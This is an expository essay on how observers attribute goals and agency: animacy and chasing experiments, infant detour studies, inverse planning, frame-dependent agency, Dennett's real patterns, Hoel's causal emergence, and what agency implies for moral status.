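In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed viewers only one small shape, which crossed an empty field and changed its speed and direction once. Viewers imagined that it was a particle under a microscope and rated it from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). They gave higher ratings the more sharply the shape turned and the more it sped up, probably because nothing visible had pushed it, so it seemed to have its own source of energy.

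Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, concluded that people's judgements of whether something is alive and whether it has a goal go together, and that the surroundings can raise or lower both. The two properties are still different, since a sleeping animal is alive but isn't pursuing a goal. If a rectangle stands exactly where a moving dot turns, the dot seems to have hit it, and viewers tend not to see the turn as intentional, even if the dot leaves in a direction that no ordinary collision would produce.

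These results suggest how people might mistake a river for an agent. A leaf on a stream speeds up and turns when it reaches a rapid. In a film that showed only the leaf, as a dot on a blank screen, the dot ought to look alive. It ought to look less alive if the film also showed the rocks and the slope. A traveller asleep in a coach on a straight road, also shown as a dot, would give viewers no reason to think the dot was alive, because it would move at a steady speed in a straight line.

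### How direct does a chase have to be?

Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl (2009) measured how directly one disc has to move toward another before people notice a chase. Several discs moved around a screen, and in some displays one of them, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". The researchers varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a straight line to the sheep. With a limit of 30 degrees, for example, the wolf could move in any direction within a 60-degree window centred on the sheep.

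People readily detected a wolf that headed almost straight for the sheep, but they did worse as the limit increased, even though the wolf was still closing in. Gao, Newman and Scholl called such pursuit "stalking": it is real, but people can't readily see it. A simple calculation shows how effective it can be. If the wolf's headings are spread evenly up to an angle *θ* on either side of the direct line, its average speed towards a distant, stationary sheep is its full speed multiplied by sin *θ* / *θ*, with *θ* in radians:

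| Largest departure from the direct line | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress towards the sheep, as a share of full speed | 100% | 95% | 83% | 64% |

A wolf that strays by up to 60 degrees from a direct path loses only about a sixth of its progress, but its pursuit is much less obvious. People seem to respond to how direct the pursuit looks, which isn't a reliable guide to whether there is a pursuit.

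### Infants and detours

Infants can't describe what they saw, so researchers measure how long they look. An infant who sees the same event repeatedly looks at it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. If the infant then looks longer at one of two new events, researchers usually infer that the infant expected that event less.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method to test whether one-year-olds expect an agent to take a sensible route. According to György Gergely's later account in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, twelve-month-olds first watched a small circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the obstacle. In one test, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

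The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. A control group had watched the same jump with the rectangle standing behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked equally long at the jump and the straight path, so a general preference for watching jumps can't explain the result. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) report the same pattern in detour experiments with infants aged from six to twelve months, though one early series found it at nine and twelve months but not at six.

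Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain these results by what they call the teleological stance. On their account, an infant interprets an action by relating it to a possible goal and to the constraints of the situation, and accepts the interpretation only if the action is an efficient way to reach the goal under those constraints. Someone who knows two of these elements can work out the other:

- From the goal and the constraints, the infant predicts the action, as when the circle should go straight once the obstacle has gone.
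- From the action and the constraints, the infant infers a goal. In one animation, a small ball slips through a gap and a large ball that can't fit goes round, which makes sense if it is trying to catch the small one.
- From the action and the goal, the infant infers a constraint. If the circle jumps while a screen hides part of its path, there is probably an obstacle behind the screen.

The infant can do all this without attributing a mind to the circle. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely contrast two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the action and its end, while "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. They argue that children start with the first kind of explanation and later extend it to mental states. The 1995 paper had described the same behaviour as the intentional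 stance, Dennett's term for prediction from beliefs and desires. The theory changed along with the name, and we can't tell from looking times alone which theory is right.

The principle of efficiency doesn't rule out the river either, since water that flows around a boulder also takes the straight course if someone removes the boulder. The hollow with the uphill exit is a better test.

### Does the observer have to see a choice?

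Detour experiments usually include only one thing to approach, but Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment had two. In the version that Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball and not for a bear. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and the hand either reached for the ball in its new place or repeated its old movement and arrived at the bear. The infants looked longer when it reached for the bear, so they had apparently expected it to keep the same target rather than the same path. The same distinction separates the traveller from the water when the ends of the fork are exchanged.

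Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) found that the result depends on whether a second object is present from the start. Infants of about five and a half months watched a box move by itself towards an object. If a second object had been there all along, they expected the box to keep approaching the same object as before. If the second object appeared only in the test, they had no clear expectation. Later studies, most of them also by Luo, found similar results with human agents as well as boxes, and in infants from three and a half to twelve and a half months old.

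Luo and Baillargeon thought that the infants had attributed a goal in both cases but, when the new object appeared, didn't know which of the two the box would prefer. If so, goals would be nearly useless for prediction, because new options appear all the time. Yet somebody who sees a dog chase a cat into a crowded street expects the dog to keep chasing the cat, without first learning whether it prefers the cat to everyone else there.

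Hernik and Southgate, in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, suggested instead that infants don't attribute a goal in the first place when they see only a direct approach to a single object. To test this, they gave nine-month-olds a different kind of evidence. A red block approached the only object on the screen by going round a wall. The wall's width varied over four showings, and the block's detour varied with it. A second object then appeared where the first had been, and the first moved to the other side. A control group saw the same movements without a wall, and another saw them with a wall too short to require such a wide detour. There were 16 infants in each group:

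| What the infants saw first | Mean looking time, block goes to new object | Mean looking time, block goes to old object | Infants who looked longer at the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall that made the detour necessary | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| No wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| Wall too short to need the detour | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

Only the first group showed a statistically significant difference. None of the infants had information about the block's preferences regarding the new object, so that lack can't explain why the other two groups formed no expectation.

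The samples were small, and the differences between the first group and the two control groups only just reached statistical significance. Hernik and Southgate mention another way the older view could still be right. Infants may attribute a broad goal, "approach an object", when they see a direct approach, and a narrower one, "approach this object", when they see a detour. With one object on the screen, the two goals predict the same movement, just as "go to the sea" and "keep going west" do in a valley that runs west.

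Other experiments support the main conclusion. Infants still expect the agent to go for the same object if it first had to open a container to get at that object, with no others present. They also do so when the agent has always reached for one object while the objects beside it changed, and a new one then appears. So an observer doesn't have to see the agent choose between objects. But the successful experiments all supply some contrast that is missing when an agent goes straight to the only object present. The contrast is either with another object or with an easier way of moving that the agent would have used if it had been available.

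Infants much younger than those Woodward tested can use contrasts like these. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) reports that three-month-olds, who have not yet learned to reach for and handle objects, quickly learned what a particular person was reaching for. They treated an object as the goal if the person reached for it wherever it was, and a place as the goal if the person reached there whatever object was in it. They made no such inferences when an actor's movements were passive.

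### Seeing a goal or working it out

These findings could mean that people see goals much as they see colour or depth, quickly and without deciding to, or that they infer goals by asking what a sensible agent would do.

*The automaticity of perceiving animacy* (van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl, 2016) supports the perceptual reading. People used a cursor to collect dots of "food" that appeared around a screen. They did worse when some dart-shaped figures turned to face the cursor, even though the darts were irrelevant to the task and people had no reason to interpret them. Varrier (2025) also argues that this kind of processing begins early in perception. The researchers varied animations of moving shapes step by step and plotted how readily each person saw a social interaction. The curves were stable for each person but differed between people, so the amount of evidence needed varies from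 person to person.

The detour experiments fit the other reading better. Hernik and Southgate's three groups saw exactly the same motion and only the wall differed, so any cue that explains the results has to include the relation between the path and its surroundings. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) notes that several theorists have proposed that infants rely on cues in the motion itself, but those cues would not be enough to explain these results.

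This doesn't rule out perception, because vision also takes account of surroundings. A grey patch looks lighter against a dark background without the viewer reasoning about it. A better way to distinguish the readings would be to tell viewers a relevant fact that they can't see, such as that a hidden magnet is moving the disc. If the chase still looks like a chase, as an optical illusion still looks wrong after someone has measured it, then at least part of the process is perceptual. Heider and Simmel's viewers knew that they were watching geometrical shapes, yet one of them told a love story even while joking that the lovers lived in a two-dimensional world.

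### Planning in reverse

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) turned the idea of inference about rational action into a mathematical model. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what somebody did and works out the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, layout) ∝ P(path | goal, layout) × P(goal | layout)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the probability of a path given a goal, the model assumes that agents usually choose efficient actions but sometimes make mistakes. The parameter *β* sets how strongly they favour the better action.

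The three researchers showed people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with several possible goals marked. At various points, people rated how likely each goal was. The model's probabilities matched these ratings closely, and did so better than a simple rule based on the agent's latest movement. In some of the experiments, the model had to allow for the agent changing its goal on the way. People apparently allow for this too, since a sudden turn made them give less weight to the earlier part of the path.

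A simplified version of the calculation also explains the three groups of infants. Suppose there are three routes to an object: a direct one of 4 steps, a narrow detour of 6 and a wide detour of 8. An agent that wants to reach the object chooses among the open routes, and each extra step makes a route half as likely. The rival hypothesis is that the block ignores both the object and any wall, so it sets off along each route with a probability of 1/3. In every case, the observer sees it take the wide detour:

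| Layout | Probability if the object is the goal | Probability on the rival hypothesis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long wall, only the wide detour is open | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Short wall, both detours are open | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| No wall, all three routes are open | 1/21 | 1/3 | 0.14 |

Seeing the same movement triples the odds of a goal when the wall is long, but cuts them to a seventh when there is no wall. The figures are invented, but any model in which agents prefer short routes will rank the layouts in this order.

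A close match between the model and people's ratings doesn't prove that people carry out these calculations, because a quicker process could produce similar answers. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum also address a narrower question than the comparison of agents with devices did, since they assume that there is an agent with a goal and ask only which goal it has. If the moving thing were water running through a landscape, the model would still divide its probabilities among the marked places, because it has no hypothesis for movement without a goal.

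### When people are wrong

Most of these experiments have no correct answer against which to check people's judgements. If 33 out of 34 viewers see living things in a film of cardboard shapes, that shows how strongly the film suggests living things, but not whether the shapes have goals. The viewers may not have been mistaken, since people can describe a triangle as jealous without believing that it is. But someone who trusts such impressions will attribute goals to things that have none, such as the dot that turns on an empty screen or the leaf on the stream.

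People also miss real goals. An infant who sees somebody touch a toy with the back of the hand doesn't seem to treat the toy as the goal, though a person may have a good reason to touch it that way. A traveller who follows the only road to the sea gives observers as little evidence of a goal as the box that approaches a lone object.

The chasing experiments come closest to measuring accuracy, because the researchers know which disc they programmed to pursue another. In these experiments, people can miss a pursuer even when it closes in on its target at a large fraction of its full speed. A correct answer shows only that someone picked out the disc with the pursuit rule, not whether following that rule amounts to having a goal.

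## Is agency a fact about the system or about the description?

Whether a disc has a goal just because it follows a pursuit rule may depend on what the person asking is willing to count as a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that something similar holds for every part of the definition of an agent. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out and treat adaptation as a fourth condition. Each of the four, they argue, requires a prior choice:

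- Somebody has to draw the boundary of the system. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Somebody has to choose the causal variables that show whether the system is the source of its action. *Discovering Agents* says itself that its test is relative to the variables in the graph.
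- Somebody has to decide which goals are meaningful. Otherwise a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.
- Somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A rule that gives one output in hot weather and another in cold weather is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't if the standard is a change in the rule.

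These four choices make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues conclude that any system's agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't formally define a frame or give a proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice.

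Not all of their examples support such a strong conclusion. Moving Bohr's boundary changes which agent we are talking about, the person or the person with the stick, but there is an agent either way. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. But they claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of causal variables give opposite results. So there could still be systems for which every plausible frame gives the same result, even if measuring agency always requires a frame.

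### Relative need not mean arbitrary

Velocity is also relative to a frame. If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train passes a station at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the station. Neither figure is more correct, but once somebody has chosen the station as the frame, the only correct figure is 31, whatever anyone would prefer.

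Agency, like velocity, is relative to a frame. By choosing the frame, the observer chooses what question to ask, but the system still determines the answer. For example, if an observer uses the causal test and records which branch the water takes and where each branch leads, the water fails the test, whatever the observer wants.

Anyone can also convert between frames of motion. To get the speed relative to the station, we add 30 to the speed relative to the train. No such rule exists for agency, partly because nobody has defined its frames precisely enough. If a river is adaptable in a record of ten-year averages, we still can't tell whether it is adaptable over a day. But the two frames need not conflict, because an observer who knew everything the river would do in every condition could work out both verdicts.

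Some facts about motion don't depend on the frame. The walking passenger moves 1 metre per second faster than a seated one, whether we measure from the train or from the station. There may be similar facts about agents. When the engineers swap the far ends of the fork, the informed traveller changes branch and the water doesn't. A coarser description may omit this difference, and it may not count as agency under a stricter definition of a goal, but the difference exists in either case.

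Agency differs from velocity in a way that counts against calling the choice of frame "arbitrary". The laws of motion hold equally well in any steadily moving frame, but some frames for judging agency lead to much better predictions than others. Abel and colleagues could reply that valuing prediction is itself a choice. It is, but nearly everybody makes it for good reasons, and people don't usually call such a choice arbitrary.

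Frame-dependence doesn't stop agency from being an objective feature of a system, though Kagan and colleagues object that it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. The train passenger's velocity relative to the station is a relation between two things, and it is still objective. The objection would be serious if people could choose any frame they liked, since anyone could then get the verdict they wanted. Kagan and colleagues' own test also depends on a frame, because deciding which slow changes count as changes of rule is the fourth of the choices Abel and colleagues describe.

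### Descriptions that win bets

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a position between the view that goals and beliefs are things inside the head and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation. He began with a simpler case, a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if the noise isn't too bad, a shorter message will do, such as "five black squares, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

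The size of the saving is easy to estimate. If noise changes each dot with probability *p*, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 900 × [−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)] bits. The few extra bits that describe the squares are left out here:

| Share of dots changed | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the message in bits | 73 | 422 | 730 | 900 |

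When a quarter of the dots are changed, describing the squares still shortens the message by almost a fifth. When half are changed, it doesn't shorten the message at all, even though the same program drew the squares before adding the noise. On Dennett's view, the last picture has no discernible pattern, so knowing where a picture came from isn't enough to make a pattern real.

His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. One rule decides whether a cell will be on at the next step from how many of its eight neighbours are on now. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. Anyone who applied the rule to every cell could predict the whole grid perfectly. But someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict its next move by working out the best one, instead of following trillions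 of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. These predictions would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it, but they take so much less computation that a few mistakes can be acceptable.

Betting on a description's predictions can expose its errors. Anyone can say that a river wants to reach the sea, but someone who bets that it will get there loses money if a landslide turns the valley inland. Dennett makes the same point about astrology, whose followers see elaborate patterns in events. He says that people have got rich by selling these patterns to others, but never by betting on them.

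Two people can also win by betting on different patterns. Suppose Jones uses a rough rule that is right two times in three, while Brown uses a complicated one that is right 95 per cent of the time but takes three times as long to apply. Each bet is one coin at even odds. In the time Brown makes 100 bets and gains 90 coins, Jones makes 300 and gains 100. Brown can say that Jones dismisses part of the pattern as noise, and Jones can reply that the rough rule earns more.

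Dennett thinks two good interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires may predict different things. One may predict that she will order the steak and the other the lobster. If both do well over the years, and neither can be improved by studying its mistakes, he sees no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because the two scales describe the same temperature in different numbers and never disagree about the weather.

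This leaves the question of which goal a traveller has more open than the question of whether the traveller has one. Two observers might describe the traveller equally well, one as wanting to reach the sea and the other as wanting to reach the inn on the beach, while someone who described the traveller as running downhill would do badly. With a thermostat, even whether there is a goal may be open, since a description with a goal and one without are about equally short.

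These comparisons leave out the background knowledge that a description relies on. "Wants to reach the sea" is a short description only for someone who already knows how people with wants behave. That knowledge takes a lot of space to write down, but an observer can reuse it for every traveller, so it adds little to the description of each one. The same knowledge doesn't shorten the description of a river, because "runs downhill" is already short.

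### More causal information in less detail

On Dennett's account, the coarse description of the chess computer saves work but gives up some accuracy. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), arguing that a coarse description can carry more information about what causes what than a fully detailed one. If so, describing a traveller by goals might be more than a convenience for people who can't follow every neuron.

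Hoel measures this with a quantity called effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and measures, in bits, how much the chosen state reveals about the next one. The experimenter has to set the state rather than just watch, because one thing can predict another without causing it. Hoel's *a primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which could predict air conditioner sales in July.

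His simplest case has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, each with a probability of 1/7. The eighth state is always followed by itself. When the experimenter chooses all eight equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. If the system started in one of the first seven, knowing the exact starting state leaves log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty. If it started in the eighth, no uncertainty remains. Hoel then groups the first seven states into one, which leaves two states that always repeat themselves. The effective information is:

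- in detail: 3 − (7/8) × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits (Hoel prints 0.55)
- grouped: log<sub>2</sub> 2 − 0 = 1 bit

Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. Most of the differences the detailed description records don't affect what happens next, and the grouped description leaves them out.

But the experimenter has also changed how often the system starts in the eighth state, from one time in eight in the detailed version to one in two in the grouped version. Suppose the experimenter keeps all eight states but starts in the eighth half of the time, dividing the other half evenly among the first seven. The next state then has an entropy of about 2.40 bits, which falls to 1.40 bits once the starting state is known, so the starting state gives exactly 1 bit of information about the next. The detailed description therefore carries just as much information as the grouped one when the mix of starting states is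 the same.

Hoel makes this connection explicit by comparing a system to a communication channel, which carries the most information when the sender chooses a suitable mix of signals. He thinks of the grouped description as a way of choosing that mix. The gain is then real, but it depends on somebody adopting the rule that every state in a description gets equal weight.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, therefore argues that Hoel's measure supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what investigators can learn. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson saw little new in the idea. In remarks on another of Hoel's essays, which he repeats in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, he says even the most orthodox reductionist would find little to reject, since everybody uses higher layers of description to make predictions and tell useful causal stories.

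Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's measure can group states with quite different effects, which makes it ambiguous what an intervention on the group would do. They use total cholesterol as an example. Suppose its two main components have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising total cholesterol then has no definite effect unless we specify which component rises. Hoel averages over all the ways of producing the coarse state, with equal weights, but nothing in the patient's body requires those weights. This objection doesn't apply to the eight-state case, whose first seven states have identical effects, but it does apply to Hoel's next example, which groups seven states that behave differently and still shows a gain, from 0.81 bits to 1.

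Eberhardt and Lee's other objection concerns time. Grouping a system's states and then following the grouped system for two steps should give the same result as following the detailed system for two steps and then grouping its states. They show that with Hoel's method the results often differ, so the description that "emerges" may depend on how often the investigator looks.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory. He replaces effective information with two quantities, sufficiency and necessity. If *c* is a possible cause and *e* its effect, then:

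- sufficiency = P(*e* | *c*)
- necessity = 1 − P(*e* | some other cause in place of *c*)

For instance, the exact position and motion of every particle in a room may be sufficient to produce a thermostat reading of 20 degrees, but the room's temperature is necessary and the exact arrangement isn't, because countless other arrangements would give the same reading. To score a whole description, Hoel can average sufficiency and necessity over the system, add the two averages and subtract 1. In the eight-state case, the detailed description scores 0.25 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.14 and the grouped one scores 1, so the gain is even larger than before.

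In the revised theory, Hoel also records what each successively coarser description adds, instead of selecting a single best description as in the old theory. He discards groupings that don't fit the way the detailed system develops, which partly answers the objection about time. He still gives every state at a given scale equal weight. He defends this as treating all possible interventions alike, but the set of possible interventions differs at each scale.

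### Rivers gain as well

Suppose water can be in any of eight places on either side of a ridge. Seven are west of the ridge, including a lake, and water that starts in any of the seven is in that lake an hour later. The eighth is a lake east of the ridge, where water stays put. This model is crude, but it has the same structure as an ordinary watershed.

If an experimenter puts water in each of the eight places equally often, it ends up in the west lake seven times in eight, so the entropy of the result is 0.54 bits. Because the starting place determines where the water goes, the effective information is also 0.54 bits. If the experimenter records only "west of the ridge" or "east of the ridge", the effective information rises to 1 bit. These figures match those in Hoel's case, although nothing here is random. On the revised measure, the score rises from 0.25 to 1.

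Water therefore scores higher on Hoel's measure when it is described more coarsely, and we should expect this to be common. Grouping states raises the measure whenever many states lead to the same next state, as happens wherever streams join.

If all eight places drain to one lake, however, effective information, Hoel's original measure, is zero for the individual places and for any grouping of them, because the starting place makes no difference to the result. Samengo's measure, which treats lost information about the starting place as the sign of a goal, gives three bits, the maximum for eight places. Complete convergence therefore scores lowest on Hoel's measure and highest on Samengo's. A traveller who reaches the same harbour from every village would also score zero on Hoel's measure if the record contained only locations.

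Hoel's work is still useful against the argument that only the most detailed description can be causally accurate. But it applies to coarse descriptions in general, so it supports descriptions that refer to watersheds as much as those that refer to wants. An observer can't use it to identify which coarse descriptions are descriptions of agents.

### Two brains with the same score

Larissa Albantakis proposed a way to find a system's boundary without relying on an observer to draw it. The simulated creatures in *A Tale of Two Animats* live in a small world where blocks fall from above, and they must move left or right to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. A creature's brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced creatures that never made a mistake.

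Six of those 13 had brains with feedback connections. Albantakis compared one of these brains with another in which signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. Both creatures score perfectly. "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" summarizes the behaviour of both very well, and an observer watching them play would have no grounds for calling only one of them an agent.

Albantakis then uses integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness, to check whether every part of a system both affects the rest and is affected by it. The theory's measure, Φ, is roughly how much information about its own past and future states the system would lose if it were divided at its weakest point. In the one-way brain, at least one part is unaffected by the others, so Φ is zero and any boundary around the brain is the observer's choice. In the other brain,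 two hidden elements constrain each other and form a unit whose boundary follows from their connections. The sensors and motors are outside that boundary.

This is a serious answer to the claim that boundaries are up to the observer, but it is incomplete because the calculation needs a list of elements and their possible states to begin with, and it treats all past states as equally likely. Feedback also seems too common to distinguish agents from natural processes. A steep stream would presumably have little or no integration, since each stretch affects the one below and hardly affects the one above, but a lake's level and its outflow affect each other.

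Albantakis says that even the integrated creatures are a long way from having goals of their own, and that nobody yet knows what structure that would take. She also accepts that a brain without feedback could in principle perform any task if it had enough elements and enough time. The creatures evolved more integrated brains when the task was harder, probably because feedback lets a brain do the same task with fewer elements. Skill is therefore some evidence of integration, but a perfect score at a simple game doesn't establish it.

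### Goals that work together

Other realists look for internal representations of goals. Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that these aren't enough for agency if the goals don't fit together. An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance can ascribe goals only where the behaviour makes sense as a whole, so the method ensures some coherence. But the goals a realist finds represented inside a system might conflict, so that pursuing one might keep undoing progress towards another.

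Imagine a traveller who plans a sensible route to the sea every morning and a sensible route home every afternoon. Each walk, taken alone, is clearly directed at a goal. But if the traveller can't weigh the two goals against each other, they will undo each morning's progress in the afternoon and never reach the sea. Shea's example in *Representation and Agency* is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of their friends. Unless they trade one against the other in a fairly stable way, one action will keep spoiling what another was meant to achieve.

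The requirement comes in degrees, since people are often inconsistent and are still agents. Shea thinks it becomes more important as a system gets better at planning, because more elaborate planning creates more chances for conflict. He proposes it as one of the ways AI systems can be more or less agent-like, and he thinks engineers who want to build agents will have to design or train for it. He argues that realists should add this requirement to their accounts, but he doesn't claim that realism is right.

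A river never pursues conflicting goals, but only because it has no goals at all. Checking for unity of purpose therefore can't replace the search for goals, though it could help an observer who has already found some. For example, the observer could check whether a traveller accepts a two-mile detour to avoid a cold ford on Monday but refuses a half-mile detour around the same ford on Tuesday, when nothing else has changed.

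Biologists disagree along similar lines. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes organisms that really are agents from organisms that act as if they were. He suspects that "agency" is often just a grander name for flexible behaviour, which biologists already study. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco says that natural selection explains why organisms pursue the goals they do, and that nobody can test whether an organism sets its own goals unless it can report on its mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency, as she means it, involves no conscious desire or intention and is a testable hypothesis.

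The essay sides with agency, using the example of a hare running from a fox. On its account, the hare acquired the goal of escaping when the fox appeared, and it is really trying to escape. DiFrisco could accept every fact in this description and add that a mechanism produced them all. A case where only one of the two descriptions applies would help decide between "really trying" and "as if trying".

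### Could a list of answers be an agent?

The philosopher Ned Block described such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he asked whether behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds one that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person until the conversation exceeded that length, but it does nothing except search. Block concluded that the only intelligence it showed was that of its programmers.

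The list of directions to the sea was a small version of this machine. A complete version would have an entry for every possible history of the journey. If the traveller receives one of four pieces of news at each fork, a table for 20 forks needs 4<sup>20</sup> entries, more than a trillion, for the last fork alone. For 100 forks, it needs about 10<sup>60</sup>, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Whoever wrote the table would have to work out the best branch for every history in advance.

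A walker who followed this table would go round obstacles and take a new branch after hearing that the far ends had changed places. Because each entry depends on the whole history, the walker would also seem to learn. No behavioural test within the 100 forks could distinguish this walker from a traveller who wanted to reach the sea.

The walker seems to have a goal by Dennett's standard of real patterns, since "wants to reach the sea" is much shorter than the table and predicts the same moves. The realist accounts give the opposite answer. For Kagan and colleagues, the table can't be an agent because it is a fixed rule that uses a record of past inputs. On a view like Shea's, the behaviour is coherent, but the table contains no goals that the walker weighs against each other. *Discovering Agents* would probably treat the writer and the table together as an agent, as it does a thermostat and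 its designers.

More plausibly, the walker's behaviour is organised around a goal, but the writer of the table did the organising. The walker is then an agent under a definition that requires only behaviour organised in this way, but not under one that requires the system itself to do the organising. Under the second definition, behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent.

Dennett's supporters can fairly answer that nobody could ever build the table. This affects what we can infer from a system's success, even if it doesn't fix the definition. A real traveller who finds the way through 100 varied forks can't be using a table larger than the Earth, so something more compact must be producing the choices. The more varied the conditions in which a system succeeds, the safer it is to infer that it works out what to do as it goes.

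Behaviour isn't necessary for agency either. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player at the table may lose because of the cards. That player is still able to make better decisions than the others, even if one evening's results don't show it.

### Moral status

Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description may matter for how people ought to treat the system. A moral agent can do right or wrong, while a moral patient has interests that others ought to take into account. Floridi and Sanders separated moral agency from responsibility, so on their view a program can be a source of harm without deserving blame. Calling the program an agent also doesn't imply that anything is good or bad for it. If "agent" means only this, then letting a system's status as an agent vary with the level of abstraction does little harm.

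Long and colleagues (2024), whose work Shea cites for the term "robust" agency, treat that kind of agency as a possible ground for moral patienthood in AI systems, alongside consciousness. This makes frame-dependence much harder to accept. The traveller was plainly an agent in a record of one day and barely appeared in a record of several centuries, but whether it is wrong to push the traveller off a cliff can't depend on which record we use.

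One way to avoid this result is to base moral status on consciousness alone, so that a verdict about agency doesn't affect it. Another is to say that only some frames are relevant to ethics, such as those that include what the system itself can detect and pursue. A realist can say instead that moral status depends on the internal organisation that the walker with the table lacks. This last answer explains why burning the table seems to wrong its owner, if anyone, and not the table. But it also means performing well in conversation or in a maze would not settle how we should treat a machine.

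Kagan and colleagues hold that we should describe two systems in the same terms if they process information in the same way, whatever they are made of, but that this doesn't give the systems the same moral status. Moral status may depend on which other properties they have and how many. They also warn that people who judge agency by outward performance alone may assign responsibility or moral status where neither belongs.

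Even people who agree that a system is a moral patient may not know what would be good for it. If Dennett is right that two interpretations can fit somebody's behaviour equally well, two people who want to help may disagree about what would help. They can usually ask a human being, though the answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. If a system has several goals and no stable way of trading them off, the condition that worries Shea, there may not yet be a fact about which goal to promote.
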